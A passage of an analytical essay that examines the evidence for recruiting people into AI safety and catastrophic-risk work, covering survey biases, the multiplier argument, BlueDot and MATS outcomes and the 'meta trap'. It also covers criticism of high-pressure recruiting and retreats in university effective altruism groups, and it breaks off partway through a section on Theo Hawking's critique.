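This last problem is worse in both Open Philanthropy surveys. Rose called the 2020 data "primarily data about success stories". The sample could not have included someone who took an introductory fellowship, disliked it and went to medical school, or someone who might have worked on pandemics but was put off by an overbearing organiser. Respondents rarely reported harm, and negative ratings made up less than 10% of the points for all but a few influences, as one would expect from a sample that excludes people who were driven away.

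The way Rose and Zabel found respondents also biases the results in the programmes' favour. A biosecurity researcher who trained at a school of public health and had never heard of EA was unlikely to know the advisors, and would have struggled to meet the fourth condition for an invitation. The 25% in the later survey therefore covers only people whom the funder and its contacts could find. The share who credit a student group is probably lower among everyone who works on catastrophic risks.

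It can be hard to tell which influence deserves credit for a person's career choice. Multiplier, the newsletter where Bergal's post first appeared, includes the story of Catherine Brewer, who works on AI governance at Coefficient Giving. Brewer found 80,000 Hours online before university, read *Doing Good Better*, joined the Oxford group and argued about AI safety with friends there. Someone from the group suggested a summer research fellowship, and a second fellowship on AI governance followed. Brewer then applied for a job at Open Philanthropy.

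A survey could count Brewer as a success for the website, the book, the group and each of the two fellowships. Perhaps all of them were necessary, or perhaps Brewer, who was searching for ways to do good before starting at Oxford, would have found another route. If five programmes each count the same person as one recruit, adding up their evaluations gives five recruits.

Some respondents in 2020 had founded or run the groups they credited, and a few said that this was how the group had influenced them. Running a group influences people much more than attending its events, so the average member probably gets less from a group than these answers suggest.

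Even an honest respondent can't observe what would have happened otherwise. The 2020 survey asked people what had raised their impact above the "default outcome" for peers of similar ability and background, such as siblings or classmates. This prompt is sensible, but it compares respondents with other people, while a group's counterfactual effect depends on what the same person would have done without it. The survey also asked whether something else could have had a similar effect, but none of the four published measures uses those answers.

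The most common mistake is to confuse the share of risk workers who credit a group with the share of group members who become risk workers. A finding that 25% of risk workers credit a group doesn't show how good groups are at producing risk workers, because it leaves out how many people joined a group and did something else. In both of the invented cases below, a survey of all 400 risk workers would find the same 25%.

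| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk workers | 400 | 400 |
| Risk workers who credit a group | 100 (25%) | 100 (25%) |
| Everyone who ever joined a group | 2,000 | 50,000 |
| Share of members who became risk workers and credit the group | 5% | 0.2% |
| Of those 100, how many would have entered the field anyway | 80 | 20 |
| People the groups really moved | 20 | 80 |
| Share of members the groups really moved | 1% | 0.16% |

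The groups moved four times as many people in case B as in case A, but a much smaller share of their members. If each member cost a funder $200, moving one person cost $20,000 in case A and $125,000 in case B. The survey result is the same in both cases because it doesn't include the number of members or the number of people who would have gone into the work anyway.

The surveys are still useful for finding out which programmes deserve a proper test, though they are much weaker evidence on how much to spend. If the funder had thought well of a programme for years but almost nobody in the field mentioned it, that would count against the programme. Suitable people are also rare, so it makes sense to start by asking them. Rose thought the 217 respondents made up a substantial fraction of the recent recruits the survey was meant to reach.

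### A study that could measure the effect

The easiest improvement would be a comparison group. In 2020, 155 of the 217 respondents (71%) had had some contact with a local group. A researcher could find the same rate among people of the same age, university and subject who went into other work. Groups would look fairly unimportant if that rate were 60% and much more important if it were 10%, though some of the difference would still come from the kind of student who chooses to join.

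It would be more informative to follow students forward from when they apply. Groups would record everyone who applied for a fellowship, including those who dropped out, which would supply the missing number of members. They would then look up those people's jobs after five years or so, because respondents in 2020 typically took two to four years to go from first contact to being noticed. Using public career profiles, as CEA has since done for its own job counts, would avoid relying on the few people who answer follow-up surveys.

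MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors, already tracks its alumni in this way. Its experience shows that someone must also decide in advance what counts as success. One commenter on Bergal's post calculated from MATS's analysis, leaving out independent researchers, that 3 alumni had gone into AI capabilities (work that makes AI more powerful) for every 100 in safety. Another commenter, who called them "our alumni", put the ratio at one to eight, or about 12 for every 100. A critic who thinks that much safety work at AI companies speeds up dangerous technology would count some of the safety alumni differently.

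A programme would have to admit some applicants by lottery to find out how many people it moved into catastrophic-risk work. Organisers could turn away anyone clearly unsuitable, draw names from the rest, and follow both those who won a place and those who lost the draw. The people who later classify the applicants' jobs should not know who won a place.

If 2% of the applicants who lost the draw and 4% of those who won went into catastrophic-risk work, a study would need about 1,140 people in each group, or nearly 2,300 in all, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of significance. The fellowships and online courses that CEA counted in 2025 had about 1,700 graduates in total. A single campus could not run such a study, but a funder that supports most of these programmes could ask them to pool their lotteries for several years.

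The main practical obstacle to a lottery is that programmes such as Yale's fellowship and EA Global turn few applicants away. A lottery would work better for scarce resources, such as places at a retreat, paid research fellowships or money for travel to a conference. Organisers would dislike leaving their most promising applicant to chance, but they could select a few favourites without the draw and leave them out of the analysis, which would still measure the effect on everyone else.

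## The multiplier argument for recruiting others

Asya Bergal of Coefficient Giving published the 2023 survey results in March 2026 to support a larger claim, that recruiting people to work on catastrophic risks often does more good than working on the risks oneself. The reasoning is known as the multiplier argument. Someone who already does this work can spend a little more time on it, or use the same time to bring an equally able friend into it for life. Bringing in the friend nearly doubles what the first person achieves in a lifetime, because it adds a second career and takes only a little time from the first.

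The argument assumes that the work a recruiter gives up is not too valuable and that able people are fairly easy to persuade. Bergal spent most of the essay on the second assumption. As evidence that careers can be steered, many survey respondents credited a programme that set out to do so, and Bergal added accounts from nine people in the field. Max Nadeau met someone from Redwood Research at a small workshop and was offered a teaching post at its machine learning bootcamp. Nadeau had planned to spend three days in the San Francisco Bay Area but stayed six weeks, then interned at Redwood and later took a job making AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy. Marius Hobbhahn was given a copy of *Superintelligence* in the first week of university in 2015, and eight years later founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception.

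Bergal suspects that in-person events work because they make changing careers feel like a real option to people who had only read about the problem online. An event doesn't have to be especially good to do this. Recruiting would then take few resources, though all nine accounts come from people who did change careers.

Bergal's capacity-building team gave away over $150 million in 2025. It has 11 staff, about a third of Coefficient Giving's capacity for making AI grants. Bergal joined in 2021 and at first split time equally between technical research grants and recruiting, then moved entirely to recruiting in the belief that it did several times as much good, perhaps ten times. Bergal thinks the gap has since narrowed because there is now more good technical research to fund.

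Bergal's most contentious claim in the essay is that many of the people whom Redwood, Apollo, RAND, Anthropic's safety teams and similar employers are now hiring at the margin could found a recruiting organisation or help set its strategy, and would do more good there. Bergal admits having no rigorous way to compare the two jobs. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, didn't know how many of these people had the ability, but thought those who did should strongly consider it. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, agreed that the field does too little recruiting and wanted researchers to spend more of their own time on it.

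80,000 Hours' career guide *AI safety fieldbuilding* agrees with Bergal and offers some evidence that recruiters are scarce. One policy institute received thousands of applications for a three-month fellowship, but only a few qualified people applied for a job helping to run it, which was advertised at the same time. Two recruiting organisations estimate that the field will train about 2,000 research fellows in 2026 and only about 300 fellows for other work. The guide's agreement with Bergal is less independent than it looks, because Bergal's team funds 80,000 Hours and Bergal commented on drafts of the guide.

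### The argument as a formula

The gain from recruiting can be counted in years of the recruiter's own direct work:

net gain = people reached × rise in the probability of entering the field × years each entrant works there × value of a year of that work relative to the recruiter's own − direct work forgone

Suppose the recruiter has 40 working years left and spends one month on the friend. If the friend is then certain to join, stays for 40 years and is equally good at the work, the net gain is 1 × 1 × 40 × 1 − 1/12, or almost 40 years. The argument strongly influences people who accept it because, with these numbers, the recruiter would make up the month even if it raised the friend's chance of joining by only about 0.2 percentage points.

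Most recruiting adds much less than a second lifetime of work. If a month of recruiting raises a friend's chance of entering the field by 10 percentage points, the friend would stay eight years, and a year of their work is worth half a year of the recruiter's, the expected benefit is 0.4 years of the recruiter's work, or about five months. That is still a good return on a month.

Recruiting can limit a person's later career as well as take hours from other work. 80,000 Hours warns that it builds a weaker CV for jobs outside AI safety, and that people move from research into recruiting more easily than back. A commenter on Bergal's essay proposed a kind of insurance against this, with the funder promising $2,000 to $5,000 a month for up to five years to anyone who tried to start a recruiting project, failed and could not find another decent job. The commenter expected that the funder would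 seldom have to pay for long.

### BlueDot Impact and the hundred careers

The best-known worked example is BlueDot Impact, which runs online courses on AI safety. According to 80,000 Hours, its team of seven has reached more than 7,000 people since 2021, and nearly 1,000 of them now work full-time in AI safety. 80,000 Hours reasons that if the courses made each of those people only about 10% more likely to join the field, BlueDot is responsible for the equivalent of nearly 100 careers.

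The 10% applies only to the nearly 1,000 people who entered the field. Spread over all 7,000 people the courses reached, 100 careers is a rise of about 1.4 percentage points, which is the figure to use in the formula. 80,000 Hours considers 100 a reasonable approximation, though it notes that a full calculation would also have to allow for alumni who join later, alumni who leave, and the work of course facilitators who are not on the staff.

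But the 10% is an assumption. At 1%, the same courses produced 10 careers. The total also depends on whether the new entrants added to the field or took jobs that other applicants would have filled almost as well. The table below covers both possibilities, using invented numbers. Each entrant stays five years, and a year of an entrant's work is worth half a year of direct work by a BlueDot employee. The seven employees gave up 35 years of direct work between them. If entrants displace other applicants, the employer would otherwise have hired someone 80% as good, so each entrant adds only a fifth of a career.

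| Entrants who joined because of BlueDot | Displacement | Careers added | Years of work gained | Net gain in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | No | 100 | 250 | +215 |
| 10% | Yes | 20 | 50 | +15 |
| 1% | No | 10 | 25 | −10 |
| 1% | Yes | 2 | 5 | −30 |

BlueDot breaks even at an effect of 1.4% without displacement and 7% with it. So the case for BlueDot holds under one pessimistic assumption at a time only if the effect is near 10%.

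The organisers of a 2022 course that later became part of BlueDot checked what its students were doing two years later. Of the 342 people admitted, 18 were already working on AI safety when the course began, and 123 were by early 2024. Of the 105 newcomers, 85 had said in their applications that they wanted to enter the field. The other 20 had different plans or none, and the organisers believed that most of them would not have entered without the course. If all 20 are credited to the course, it accounts for 19% of the newcomers and raised the share of admitted students working on AI safety by about 6 percentage points. At £440 a student, each of those 20 careers cost about £7,500.

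If that is right, 80,000 Hours' 10% figure is conservative. But the organisers were judging their own course, partly from what its alumni told them. ChatGPT also came out in November 2022, between the two counts, and many people who had never planned to work on AI changed their minds around then without taking any course. On the other hand, the course may have helped some of the 85 start sooner. If it saved all 85 six months each, that is another 42 years of work, which is not included in a count of careers.

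Another reason for doubt is that the same 80,000 Hours guide puts the whole field at "over a thousand" people in 2025, barely more than the number of BlueDot alumni it says now work there. Either the two counts define the field differently or nearly everyone in it has taken a BlueDot course. If nearly everyone has, then having taken one would be very weak evidence of why a person joined, much as having read a standard textbook is weak evidence of why someone became an economist.

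BlueDot has kept growing. BlueDot Impact's *About us* lists more than 10,000 people trained, a team of 20, $71 million raised and $12.6 million awarded in grants. The formula has no term for money, but it needs one for an organisation of this size because donors could have spent that money on research. BlueDot Impact also advertises that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months", but this includes those who would have landed such roles anyway, so it can't replace the 10%.

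### Whether there are jobs for the recruits

Displacement is a real concern for junior researchers. In late 2025 the mentoring programme MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, who described plenty of talented juniors but too few senior people to supervise them. Organisations that can't spare anyone to train a newcomer hire people who need little supervision, and they rely heavily on references from colleagues they trust. Places are also scarce one stage earlier, in training programmes. MATS had about 2,200 applicants for summer 2026 and made about 120 offers, according to an analysis of its applications. One more applicant at that stage probably adds very little.

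80,000 Hours accepts that some jobs draw hundreds of applications, but says that only a small fraction of applicants have what the employer wants, and that the best candidate is often much better than the second-best. Employers sometimes fail to fill senior posts. Recruits can also create jobs. Ryan Kidd (2023), who directs MATS, made this point in *How MATS addresses "mass movement building" concerns*, when three alumni had started teams or organisations that hired other people. More recently, MATS said that around 10% of its alumni have co-founded AI safety startups, out of 446 fellows over four years.

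The multiplier is therefore likely to be largest for people who can supervise others or start a project or organization, and much smaller for another promising student. Campus courses mostly reach students, the best of whom may become supervisors or founders, but that takes time.

### The meta trap

Effective altruists debated the multiplier argument well before the AI safety field was large. They used "meta" for work one level removed from a problem, such as raising money for a malaria charity instead of distributing nets. In 2015 Peter Hurford, who donated to such projects, warned that the movement could fall into a "meta trap". He quoted the journalist Dylan Matthews, who feared "a movement that's really good at expanding itself" without necessarily helping anyone.

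In Hurford's main example, a donor pays for a staff member, who finds mentors to advise new student groups. The groups bring in students, who graduate and give to good charities. Hurford had funded a version of this plan. Each step is meant to multiply the donor's money, but each can fail. If each of five steps has a 70% chance of working, the chain works about 17% of the time, so when it does work it must do about six times as much good as a direct donation to match it on average. People tend to overlook this, because a detailed story seems more plausible than a vague one even though each added detail makes it less likely.

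In the worst case, recruiting would lead only to more recruiting. This could happen if student groups decided that the best thing their members could do was found more student groups. Hurford compared this to "Club Club", an imaginary college club that meets only to recruit for itself. Hurford suggested examining a plan more closely the more steps it has, and keeping a substantial stake in direct work, and aimed to give half to direct work and half to recruiting. Hurford also thought that good direct work was sometimes the best recruiting, and pointed to GiveWell, which had done little marketing but attracted a major foundation through the quality of its research.

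Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours replied that most people doing meta work already knew these arguments, and that the useful question was how much meta work the movement did. Todd estimated that it received less than 5% of the movement's resources. In 2014, donors had given about $40 million on GiveWell's recommendations and a couple of million dollars to meta work. Todd guessed that the ideal share was 10–20%, whereas Hurford's even split would have meant expanding meta work tenfold from its current level. Todd said people overestimated its popularity because those who like it are the ones who attend events and post on forums. Some meta charities also had decent evidence of moving more than $10 for each dollar they spent.

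One reader added up organisations' budgets and got a share just under 10%, then revised it to about 5% after discussing with Todd what to count. Another objected that the overall share was a poor guide, since a donor should ask what the next dollar would do in each place. Stefan Schubert went further than Todd and argued that progress since the Scientific Revolution has come with more and more people doing meta work, such as improving farming instead of farming. Improving farming raises each farmer's output, so the comparison with recruiting, which only adds farmers, is a little loose.

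Todd's reply was strong in 2015, but its numbers are out of date. A third of the largest funder's AI grantmaking capacity goes to capacity building, so the movement may well have passed the 10–20% that Todd thought ideal. The comparison isn't exact, because Todd was counting money across all causes, and some of Bergal's grants pay for fellowships whose participants do research.

Rohin Shah (2016), who ran a student group and helped to coordinate others, extended Hurford's list in *Thoughts on the "Meta Trap"*. Shah wasn't worried about endless chains and wanted meta charities to get more money. Many of them also help several organisations at once, and those are unlikely to all fail. But Shah warned that errors multiply along with the benefits. If four organisations in a chain each overstate their effect by 25%, which is easy to do in good faith, the first will overstate its final effect by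 a factor of almost two and a half.

Shah also showed how double-counted credit can make a bad investment look good to everyone involved. Suppose five organisations each spend $1,000 on Alice, who as a result does an extra $2,000 worth of good. If she would not have changed course had any one of them been absent, each can correctly report that it doubled its money, even though together they spent $5,000 to produce $2,000 worth of good.

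Todd answered that credit can add up to more than 100% without anyone making a mistake, and that asking people what influenced them can also give a programme too little credit. In his example, a workshop and then a talk by another organisation each raise three people's chances of taking a giving pledge by 10 percentage points. One of them, Carla, starts at 90% and pledges after the workshop, but tells the organisers that the talk would have persuaded her anyway. The workshop gets no credit for any of the three, although it added 30 percentage points in total. Shah thought Todd got this result by choosing such small effects, and doubted that people reason so carefully when filling in a survey.

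Shah also argued that recruiters leave other people's time out of the formula. An effort to start new local groups had claimed a benefit of $187 to $1,270 per hour of staff time. Shah added about 20 hours of volunteer work per group, which lowered the range to $167–890, and guessed about $200 after allowing for groups that had probably become inactive. Todd thought volunteers mostly gave up other clubs and leisure, but an organiser at Berkeley who had spent about ten hours a week on the group there would otherwise have spent them on a class, a paid teaching job or research.

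Organisations publish their average results, but a donor needs to know what the next dollar will achieve. An organisation does its most productive work first, so the next dollar usually achieves less, although Shah accepted Todd's point that small organisations can also become more efficient as they grow. MATS's job advertisement *Impact Analyst* (September 2026) still calls the organisation's understanding of its own impact "more qualitative than it should be". MATS directs tens of millions of dollars a year toward research, and it wants the analyst to work out what one more fellow or mentor is worth.

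### If AI overtakes the recruits

Recruiting takes years to produce results, and newcomers may not have many years left in which they can contribute. One commenter on Bergal's essay expected AI to outperform top human experts by 2028. The commenter guessed that perhaps half of the people who begin serious work on AI safety in the next year will always be worse at research than AI systems, and would already be putting less effort into the early stages of the recruitment funnel.

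Another commenter disagreed, arguing that most of the good done by people in AI safety came from helping others understand the situation or from building tools that help companies and governments coordinate, and very little from their research. The first commenter conceded that their own objection was much weaker for policy and communications, but answered that people who can't contribute to research also struggle to find mentors and collaborators. A defender of recruiting said that many people, including some university students, had done useful work within a year of getting involved. On this view, only outreach to much younger people, such as high school students, would lose much of its value.

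The MATS interviews support the objection for junior technical workers. Employers said that experienced engineers get far more out of AI tools than junior ones, who often accept bad code without noticing. Within two to five years, employers expect to need fewer juniors to carry out technical work and more people who can choose research directions, judge what an AI system has produced and deal with other people. So AI is making first jobs harder to get while recruiters are sending more people to apply for them.

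But short timelines reduce the recruiter's remaining working years as well as the recruit's, which weakens the objection. Suppose AI will overtake everyone in three years, and a friend needs one year of training. A recruiter who spends a month persuading the friend loses that month but gains two years of the friend's work. Together they do 4.9 years of work instead of 3, so the recruiter's impact still grows about 1.6 times. If the training takes three years, the friend adds nothing. The value of recruiting therefore depends on whether the recruit can become useful well before the deadline, and a first-year undergraduate is a much worse bet than a 30-year-old software engineer.

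More funding may instead strengthen the case for recruiting. Another commenter expected Anthropic's shareholders to give far more to AI safety, which would leave the field short of people to fund. 80,000 Hours thought it plausible, though far from guaranteed, that a stock market listing by Anthropic could lead to a surge of donations. If the donations come, people whom recruiters have already trained will be more valuable, and those who start now may be ready in time to use the money.

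### People who already do good work

Another commenter had met dozens of people with experience in public health and other good causes who seemed to be under pressure to work on AI "regardless of skillset, experience, background or interest". The commenter asked why someone who had spent a decade feeding the homeless should give it up.

Defenders of recruiting replied that AI safety also needs managers, operations staff and people who know government, and that talented people often rule themselves out for lack of confidence. One said that Kairos, which supports AI safety student groups, words its decision emails to nudge people whose strengths may lie elsewhere toward other options, and to keep good candidates from reading too much into a rejection. Another knew two doctors with strong public health backgrounds who now do exceptional work on AI risk. This person wrote that not everyone should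 drop what they are doing, but that "we're in an emergency" and a lot of people should.

The two doctors' cases show that such a move can work, but not what happened to the patients or programmes they left. The formula leaves this out too. It subtracts the direct work the recruiter gives up, but not the work the recruit gives up. For a student with no settled plans, this omission may be small. For an experienced person, the value term should be the difference in value between their new work and their old work. If a year of a public health official's present work is worth 0.6 of a year of the recruiter's, and a year of their work on AI would be worth 0.7, recruiting them gains 0.1 per year, not 0.7.

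Recruiters who think AI risk matters vastly more than anything else will place almost no value on the work a recruit leaves behind, so almost any move into the field will look worthwhile to them. Someone who ranks the causes differently will reach a different conclusion from the same facts. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that recruiters may steer people into work that does less good than their alternatives. It thinks this is rare, because recruiters usually prompt people to consider their options more carefully, and because people tend to notice when advice doesn't suit them.

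### Recruits who advance AI capabilities

The formula also assumes that whatever the recruits do is good. A person who studies machine learning to make AI safe can use the same skills to make it more powerful, and AI companies pay well for those skills.

In 2024, 72 alumni of the first four MATS programmes, 46% of the total, answered a survey by MATS. 49% were working on AI alignment or control, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. One person (1.4%) was working on capabilities, and the commenter's ratio of 3 to 100 is based on that single answer. MATS also disclosed two more alumni working on capabilities who had answered too late to be included in the statistics. Two of the three were working on pretraining at Anthropic, the stage at which a model acquires most of its abilities. Counting all three gives a ratio of about 9 to 100, fairly close to the one in eight given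 in a later comment, which used MATS's longer-term career data. Fewer than half of the alumni replied, and those who had moved to capabilities work may have been less willing to say so.

Whether one in eight is acceptable depends on how much harm a capabilities researcher does. Kidd argued in 2023 that one additional typical MATS scholar working on safety was worth five to ten additional typical capabilities researchers. Kidd thought much capabilities work was pointless, while safety still had plenty of easy discoveries left. A commenter on Bergal's essay gave a hypothetical example. If there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a programme adds 500 to each side, the ratio improves from 10:1 to 7:1. The commenter who gave the figure of one in eight now thought that a single new safety researcher could offset about 100 capabilities researchers, but also considered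 ten a reasonable guess.

On any of these estimates, MATS produces far more safety researchers than capabilities researchers. At eight to one, it would do net harm only if one capabilities researcher undid the work of more than eight safety researchers. But the 10:1 illustration assumes that the ratio matters most. If the danger depends mainly on how fast AI advances, adding 500 people to capabilities makes things worse whatever the ratio, unless the 500 added to safety find something that still works at the faster pace. Another commenter questioned the safety jobs themselves, because making today's models more reliable can help companies build and deploy stronger ones sooner without solving the harder problem of what a far more capable system should be asked to do. If half of the safety alumni do work that helps and harms equally, the break-even point falls from eight to four.

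Kidd's other defence was that most MATS scholars would have worked in AI regardless. The typical scholar was a graduate student in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or physics, and only 10% were undergraduates. MATS also paid much less than an industry internship and required applicants to engage seriously with AI safety, to put off people who only wanted a way into the industry. This defence is fairly convincing for MATS, but less so for a campus group that introduces first-year students to AI, because those students could still have gone into medicine or law.

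Some people thought the field should grow slowly for reasons like these. An influential 2022 memo argued against "mass movement building" because it would dilute the field's quality. Kidd's *AI safety undervalues founders* points out that the leading AI companies went on to grow two- or threefold a year, apparently without harm from dilution.

The most serious charge is that efforts to recruit people to work on existential risk led, loosely speaking, to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. A commenter on Bergal's essay who raised this wrote that if those companies count, recruiting has probably done far more harm than good so far, but wasn't sure that they should count. Oliver Habryka found the conclusion plausible but not obvious, and replied that anyone who counts harms this broadly must count benefits as broadly. He said the same efforts produced a community with a long public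 record of worrying about AI for altruistic reasons, which people now turn to when they want to know what to do, and that this might be worth more than the years lost.

Bergal agreed with much of this. Bergal thinks that without the movement, the companies would have arrived somewhat later, in a world that was less prepared and would not have used the extra time well. A recruiting programme can also do little to speed up AI now that so much money and talent goes into it for other reasons. Bergal counts Sam Bankman-Fried among the substantial negatives, but judges that groups focused on catastrophic risks have done a great deal of good overall.

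Bergal's second point is stronger than the first, since nobody can observe how people would have used the extra time if progress had been slower. Habryka's demand for consistency also applies to Bergal's evidence. A programme gets credit in the surveys whenever a respondent lists it as a major influence, and the movement has to accept some responsibility for the AI companies if it uses a standard that loose. Under a stricter standard, it would bear much less of that responsibility but would also lose credit for many of the careers it claims. Because a single company can matter more than hundreds of ordinary careers, the average recruit's impact is a poor guide to the total impact under either standard.

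Habryka thinks some recruiting is predictably very good and some predictably very bad, and his rough test is where it puts people. Programmes do harm if they mostly send people to places that reward them for building more powerful AI or gaining power themselves, and do good if they put people where their main incentive is to help others see the situation accurately. By that test, a programme could be harmful even if every graduate took a job with "safety" in the title, so a ratio based on job titles wouldn't show the harm.

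## Columbia and the charge of high-pressure recruitment

Dave Banerjee ran Columbia's EA group for a year, then stepped down and left the movement. In *University EA Groups Need Fixing* (2023), he described how the recruitment funnel had worked on him and how he had then used it on other students. Career counts can't show whether his complaints were fair, because they don't distinguish students who became AI safety researchers after giving in to social pressure from those who did so after thinking hard about the arguments.

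As a freshman, Banerjee heard a rumour that the club was a cult, which made him curious. He took the introductory course in the spring and loved it. When he asked the organisers how to get more involved, they told him about EA Global in San Francisco and a retreat for longtermist community builders. The movement flew him to both three months after he joined.

He had about thirty one-on-ones at the conference and felt welcome, but at the retreat he felt lost because people kept talking about ideas he had never come across. He mostly nodded and said they made sense. After each conversation he told himself not to change his mind too much. But almost everyone he met thought AI safety was the most important problem, and he went home a longtermist who put AI safety first.

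Several months later, after rereading some critiques of EA, he concluded that he "got duped". He blamed his own poor reasoning, but he also noticed that people had rewarded him for it. At EA events, students had to explain their choice of cause only if it wasn't AI safety.

### Two students out of five

Banerjee objected mainly to the order of the syllabus. In his caricature, students spend three weeks on charities and animals, then learn that the world might end and that this matters more than everything they have discussed. In the week reserved for their own opinions, the facilitator answers any criticism with a short lecture. The final week sends them off to conferences and retreats. He admitted he was exaggerating, but thought the picture fairly accurate for courses run by excited new organisers. Commenters pointed out that the guidance for facilitators tells them to guide the discussion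 and not to push a view.

He thought the order also determined who stayed. Students who liked the weeks on existential risk, longtermism and AI kept coming, while those who preferred global health or animal welfare might wrongly conclude that EA had no place for them. Every highly engaged member he knew had settled on AI safety, except those who already cared deeply about animals or had a strong background in biology. He doubted that many of them had compared the causes carefully.

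The most damaging evidence in the post is Banerjee's account of how he treated five students in a course he was leading. In the last week, after eight weeks of readings, he asked them which problem was most pressing. Two said AI safety, two said global health and one said climate change. He urged the two who chose AI safety to apply for conferences, workshops and advanced fellowships, and did not follow up with the other three. An organiser who did this every term would end up with a group focused on AI safety even if the readings never changed anyone's mind.

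Banerjee drew a different lesson from the same five students. Neither of the two who chose AI had any background in it, which he took as a sign that something had gone wrong. One commenter asked whether students also need a background in climate science to choose climate change, or in development economics to choose global poverty. Banerjee had partly anticipated this by saying that mainstream causes deserve more initial trust. The commenter replied that this only means deferring to wider society, which didn't choose its priorities by a reliable process either. Another commenter thought two out of five was weak evidence of groupthink and suggested checking whether students could give their reasons in their own words, which is a better test than their choice of degree.

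He also called his pay outrageous. He said the money had not made him take the role more seriously, and he thought most organisers came from wealthy families and did not need it. He proposed paying only organisers in financial need, or cutting the rate to about $15 an hour. Another paid organiser, however, reported feeling guilty about the time the club took before getting funding, and at least doubling that time afterwards.

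Pay may matter more for its effect on organisers' beliefs than for its effect on their hours. A commenter on Banerjee's post suggested that an organiser who expects more money for promoting AI safety may slowly come to believe in it, because recommending something one doubts is uncomfortable. A former organiser at another university felt certain they could get money from CEA by pretending to prioritise AI or existential risk, but refused to pretend. This person never applied, so their belief about CEA was not tested.

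Banerjee suspected, however, that he was overestimating how much facilitators influence students, and that people mostly become highly engaged because their views were already close to EA's. If so, the course converts fewer people than his caricature suggests, and the group's uniformity comes mainly from who stays and whom the organisers encourage.

### Five days away from campus

Retreats differ from weekly meetings because participants can't go home and think between sessions. Banerjee argued that this weakens their defences against bad arguments. Disagreeing with the organisers in an unfamiliar place draws attention, so people who want to fit in keep quiet. A newcomer who hears a confident claim about AI can't spend the evening reading counterarguments, because the purpose of a retreat is to meet people. Newcomers have to take a lot on trust for five days, and by the time they can check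 the claims at home, they have grown used to believing them.

The guest list was also a problem, because most people at a retreat for longtermist community builders presumably agreed about AI before they arrived. They would have told Banerjee the same thing whether or not the arguments were good, so twenty such conversations gave him little more evidence than the best argument he heard. They are easy to mistake for twenty independent opinions. But he knew the theme when he applied, so it would be unfair to call the event a trick.

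Supporters of retreats agree that they are powerful. In April 2022 another organiser urged student groups to make them a top priority, arguing that changes that might otherwise take months or years could happen in a day or two. The organiser thought that able students choose careers largely to fit their sense of who they are, and that a retreat can make it feel safe to change that sense. The organiser guessed that 5–10% of participants made major changes to their priorities. In August 2023 the organiser withdrew the advice, partly because of Banerjee's post, and instead favoured workshops with a specific subject and audience.

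A commenter who had worked with the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning techniques, said its workshops deliberately used the same intensity to make people open to changing their minds. The commenter considered this risky but acceptable, because the staff taught people how to think and never told them what to conclude about AI. After learning that student groups used similar settings to promote a cause, the commenter was much less keen on continuing the university programmes as they were.

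Jessica McCurdy, who led CEA's university groups team, defended retreats in a reply to Banerjee. McCurdy argued that students rarely have time in ordinary life to think about big ideas and what they would change in response, and that meeting people who have changed careers makes a career change feel possible. McCurdy had often felt out of place at the first few retreats but didn't regret going, and was glad to return to friends who would argue against the ideas. McCurdy recommended that everyone keep such friends, and accepted that retreats can go very well or very badly.

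The best evidence on ordinary retreats comes from a CEA internship project, *Insights and Best Practices for CEA Group Support-Funded Retreats* (Farestvedt, 2024), which examined 15 of them. The typical university retreat had 15 participants and received about $2,000 from CEA, and at most retreats people cooked for themselves. This is much more modest than a flight to San Francisco, though retreats still took up a third of CEA's budget for supporting groups.

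Participants mainly reported social benefits. Farestvedt explained that these lead to impact because acquaintances become friends who feel at home in the group, and people who feel at home stay longer and may become organisers. This process resembles what worried Banerjee, who thought it a bad sign if people felt they would risk a friendship by no longer seeming impactful. A newcomer also has more to lose by rejecting a view if all their new friends share it.

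*Uses of EA retreats*, an account of a December 2021 retreat for British organisers, lists similar benefits. One person found a co-founder for a journal, and two others later held more than ten study sessions together. According to the account, people who had known nobody beforehand benefited most. They are probably also the easiest to pressure, since they have no friends there to discuss it with.

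Farestvedt also found concrete results. After two retreats, 7 of 16 participants applied for career advice from 80,000 Hours and three said they were becoming vegan. An attendee at a retreat in Hungary met a future employer in AI safety. But Farestvedt interviewed 11 organisers and only four participants, and groups generally collected their feedback on the last day. Banerjee was a convinced longtermist on the last day of his own retreat and developed doubts months later, so a survey taken that day would probably have recorded him as a success.

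### Cults and campus ministries

Other students besides Banerjee heard the word "cult". At a Cambridge freshers' fair, people at a nearby stall overheard about ten groups of three calling EA a cult after leaving its table. Perhaps 2,000 to 3,000 people passed, so this was only 1–2% of them, but the stallholders could hear only some of the conversations. In 2018 someone told EA London, a city group, that giving away books made it look like a cult, and compared the books to free Bibles. The pledge to give 10% of one's income also resembles a tithe.

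*How to prevent EA from ever turning into a cult*, a forum post from June 2022, recommended avoiding jargon, inviting speakers of different ages and backgrounds, and holding breakfast seminars for members with families. These changes would make groups more varied and easier to join, but they wouldn't do much for a student who is afraid to disagree at a retreat.

The comparison with a cult is mostly unfair. EA groups have no single leader members must obey, and people can leave. Banerjee published his criticism on the movement's own forum, received an apology from CEA's staff and planned to keep spending time with Columbia's organisers. Leaving can still be painful. The former organiser who refused to pretend to be interested in AI had enjoyed everyone's company but was now almost completely estranged from the club.

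Campus ministries are a closer comparison. In *The Revolutionary Power of Christian Retreats*, Christian Union, which has a ministry at Yale, described a fall retreat attended by one Yale student and 75 others. It wrote that students who go on retreat are declaring that their identity lies in Christ and not in achievement or status. The organiser who promoted EA retreats in 2022 had a similar view of how retreats shape students' identity, though the identity was not a Christian one.

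Christian Union retreats and EA groups differ mainly in what students know beforehand. Everyone who goes on a retreat knows what the hosts hope they will believe, while EA groups tell newcomers that they are asking an open question. If EA organisers privately count only one answer as success, the Christian Union is more honest. An EA group can fix this by rewarding careful students equally whichever cause they choose, or by stating its aim openly, as the separate Columbia AI Alignment Club does.

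### Scripts, records and the quick believer

One of the critiques that Banerjee reread was "Bad Omens", a May 2022 forum post by Theo Hawking. Hawking had known about EA for years before university but avoided the local group because its offer of a walk and career advice with a committee member seemed too eager. A friend who took the introductory course at another university was invited to criticise the basic arguments. When he did, the organisers thanked him but gave him no satisfying answer, and they built the later sessions on the claims he had disputed. Another friend was already in a career that 80,000 Hours recommends but stayed out of EA because it seemed impossible to be only partly involved.

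Hawking objected to three practices in particular:

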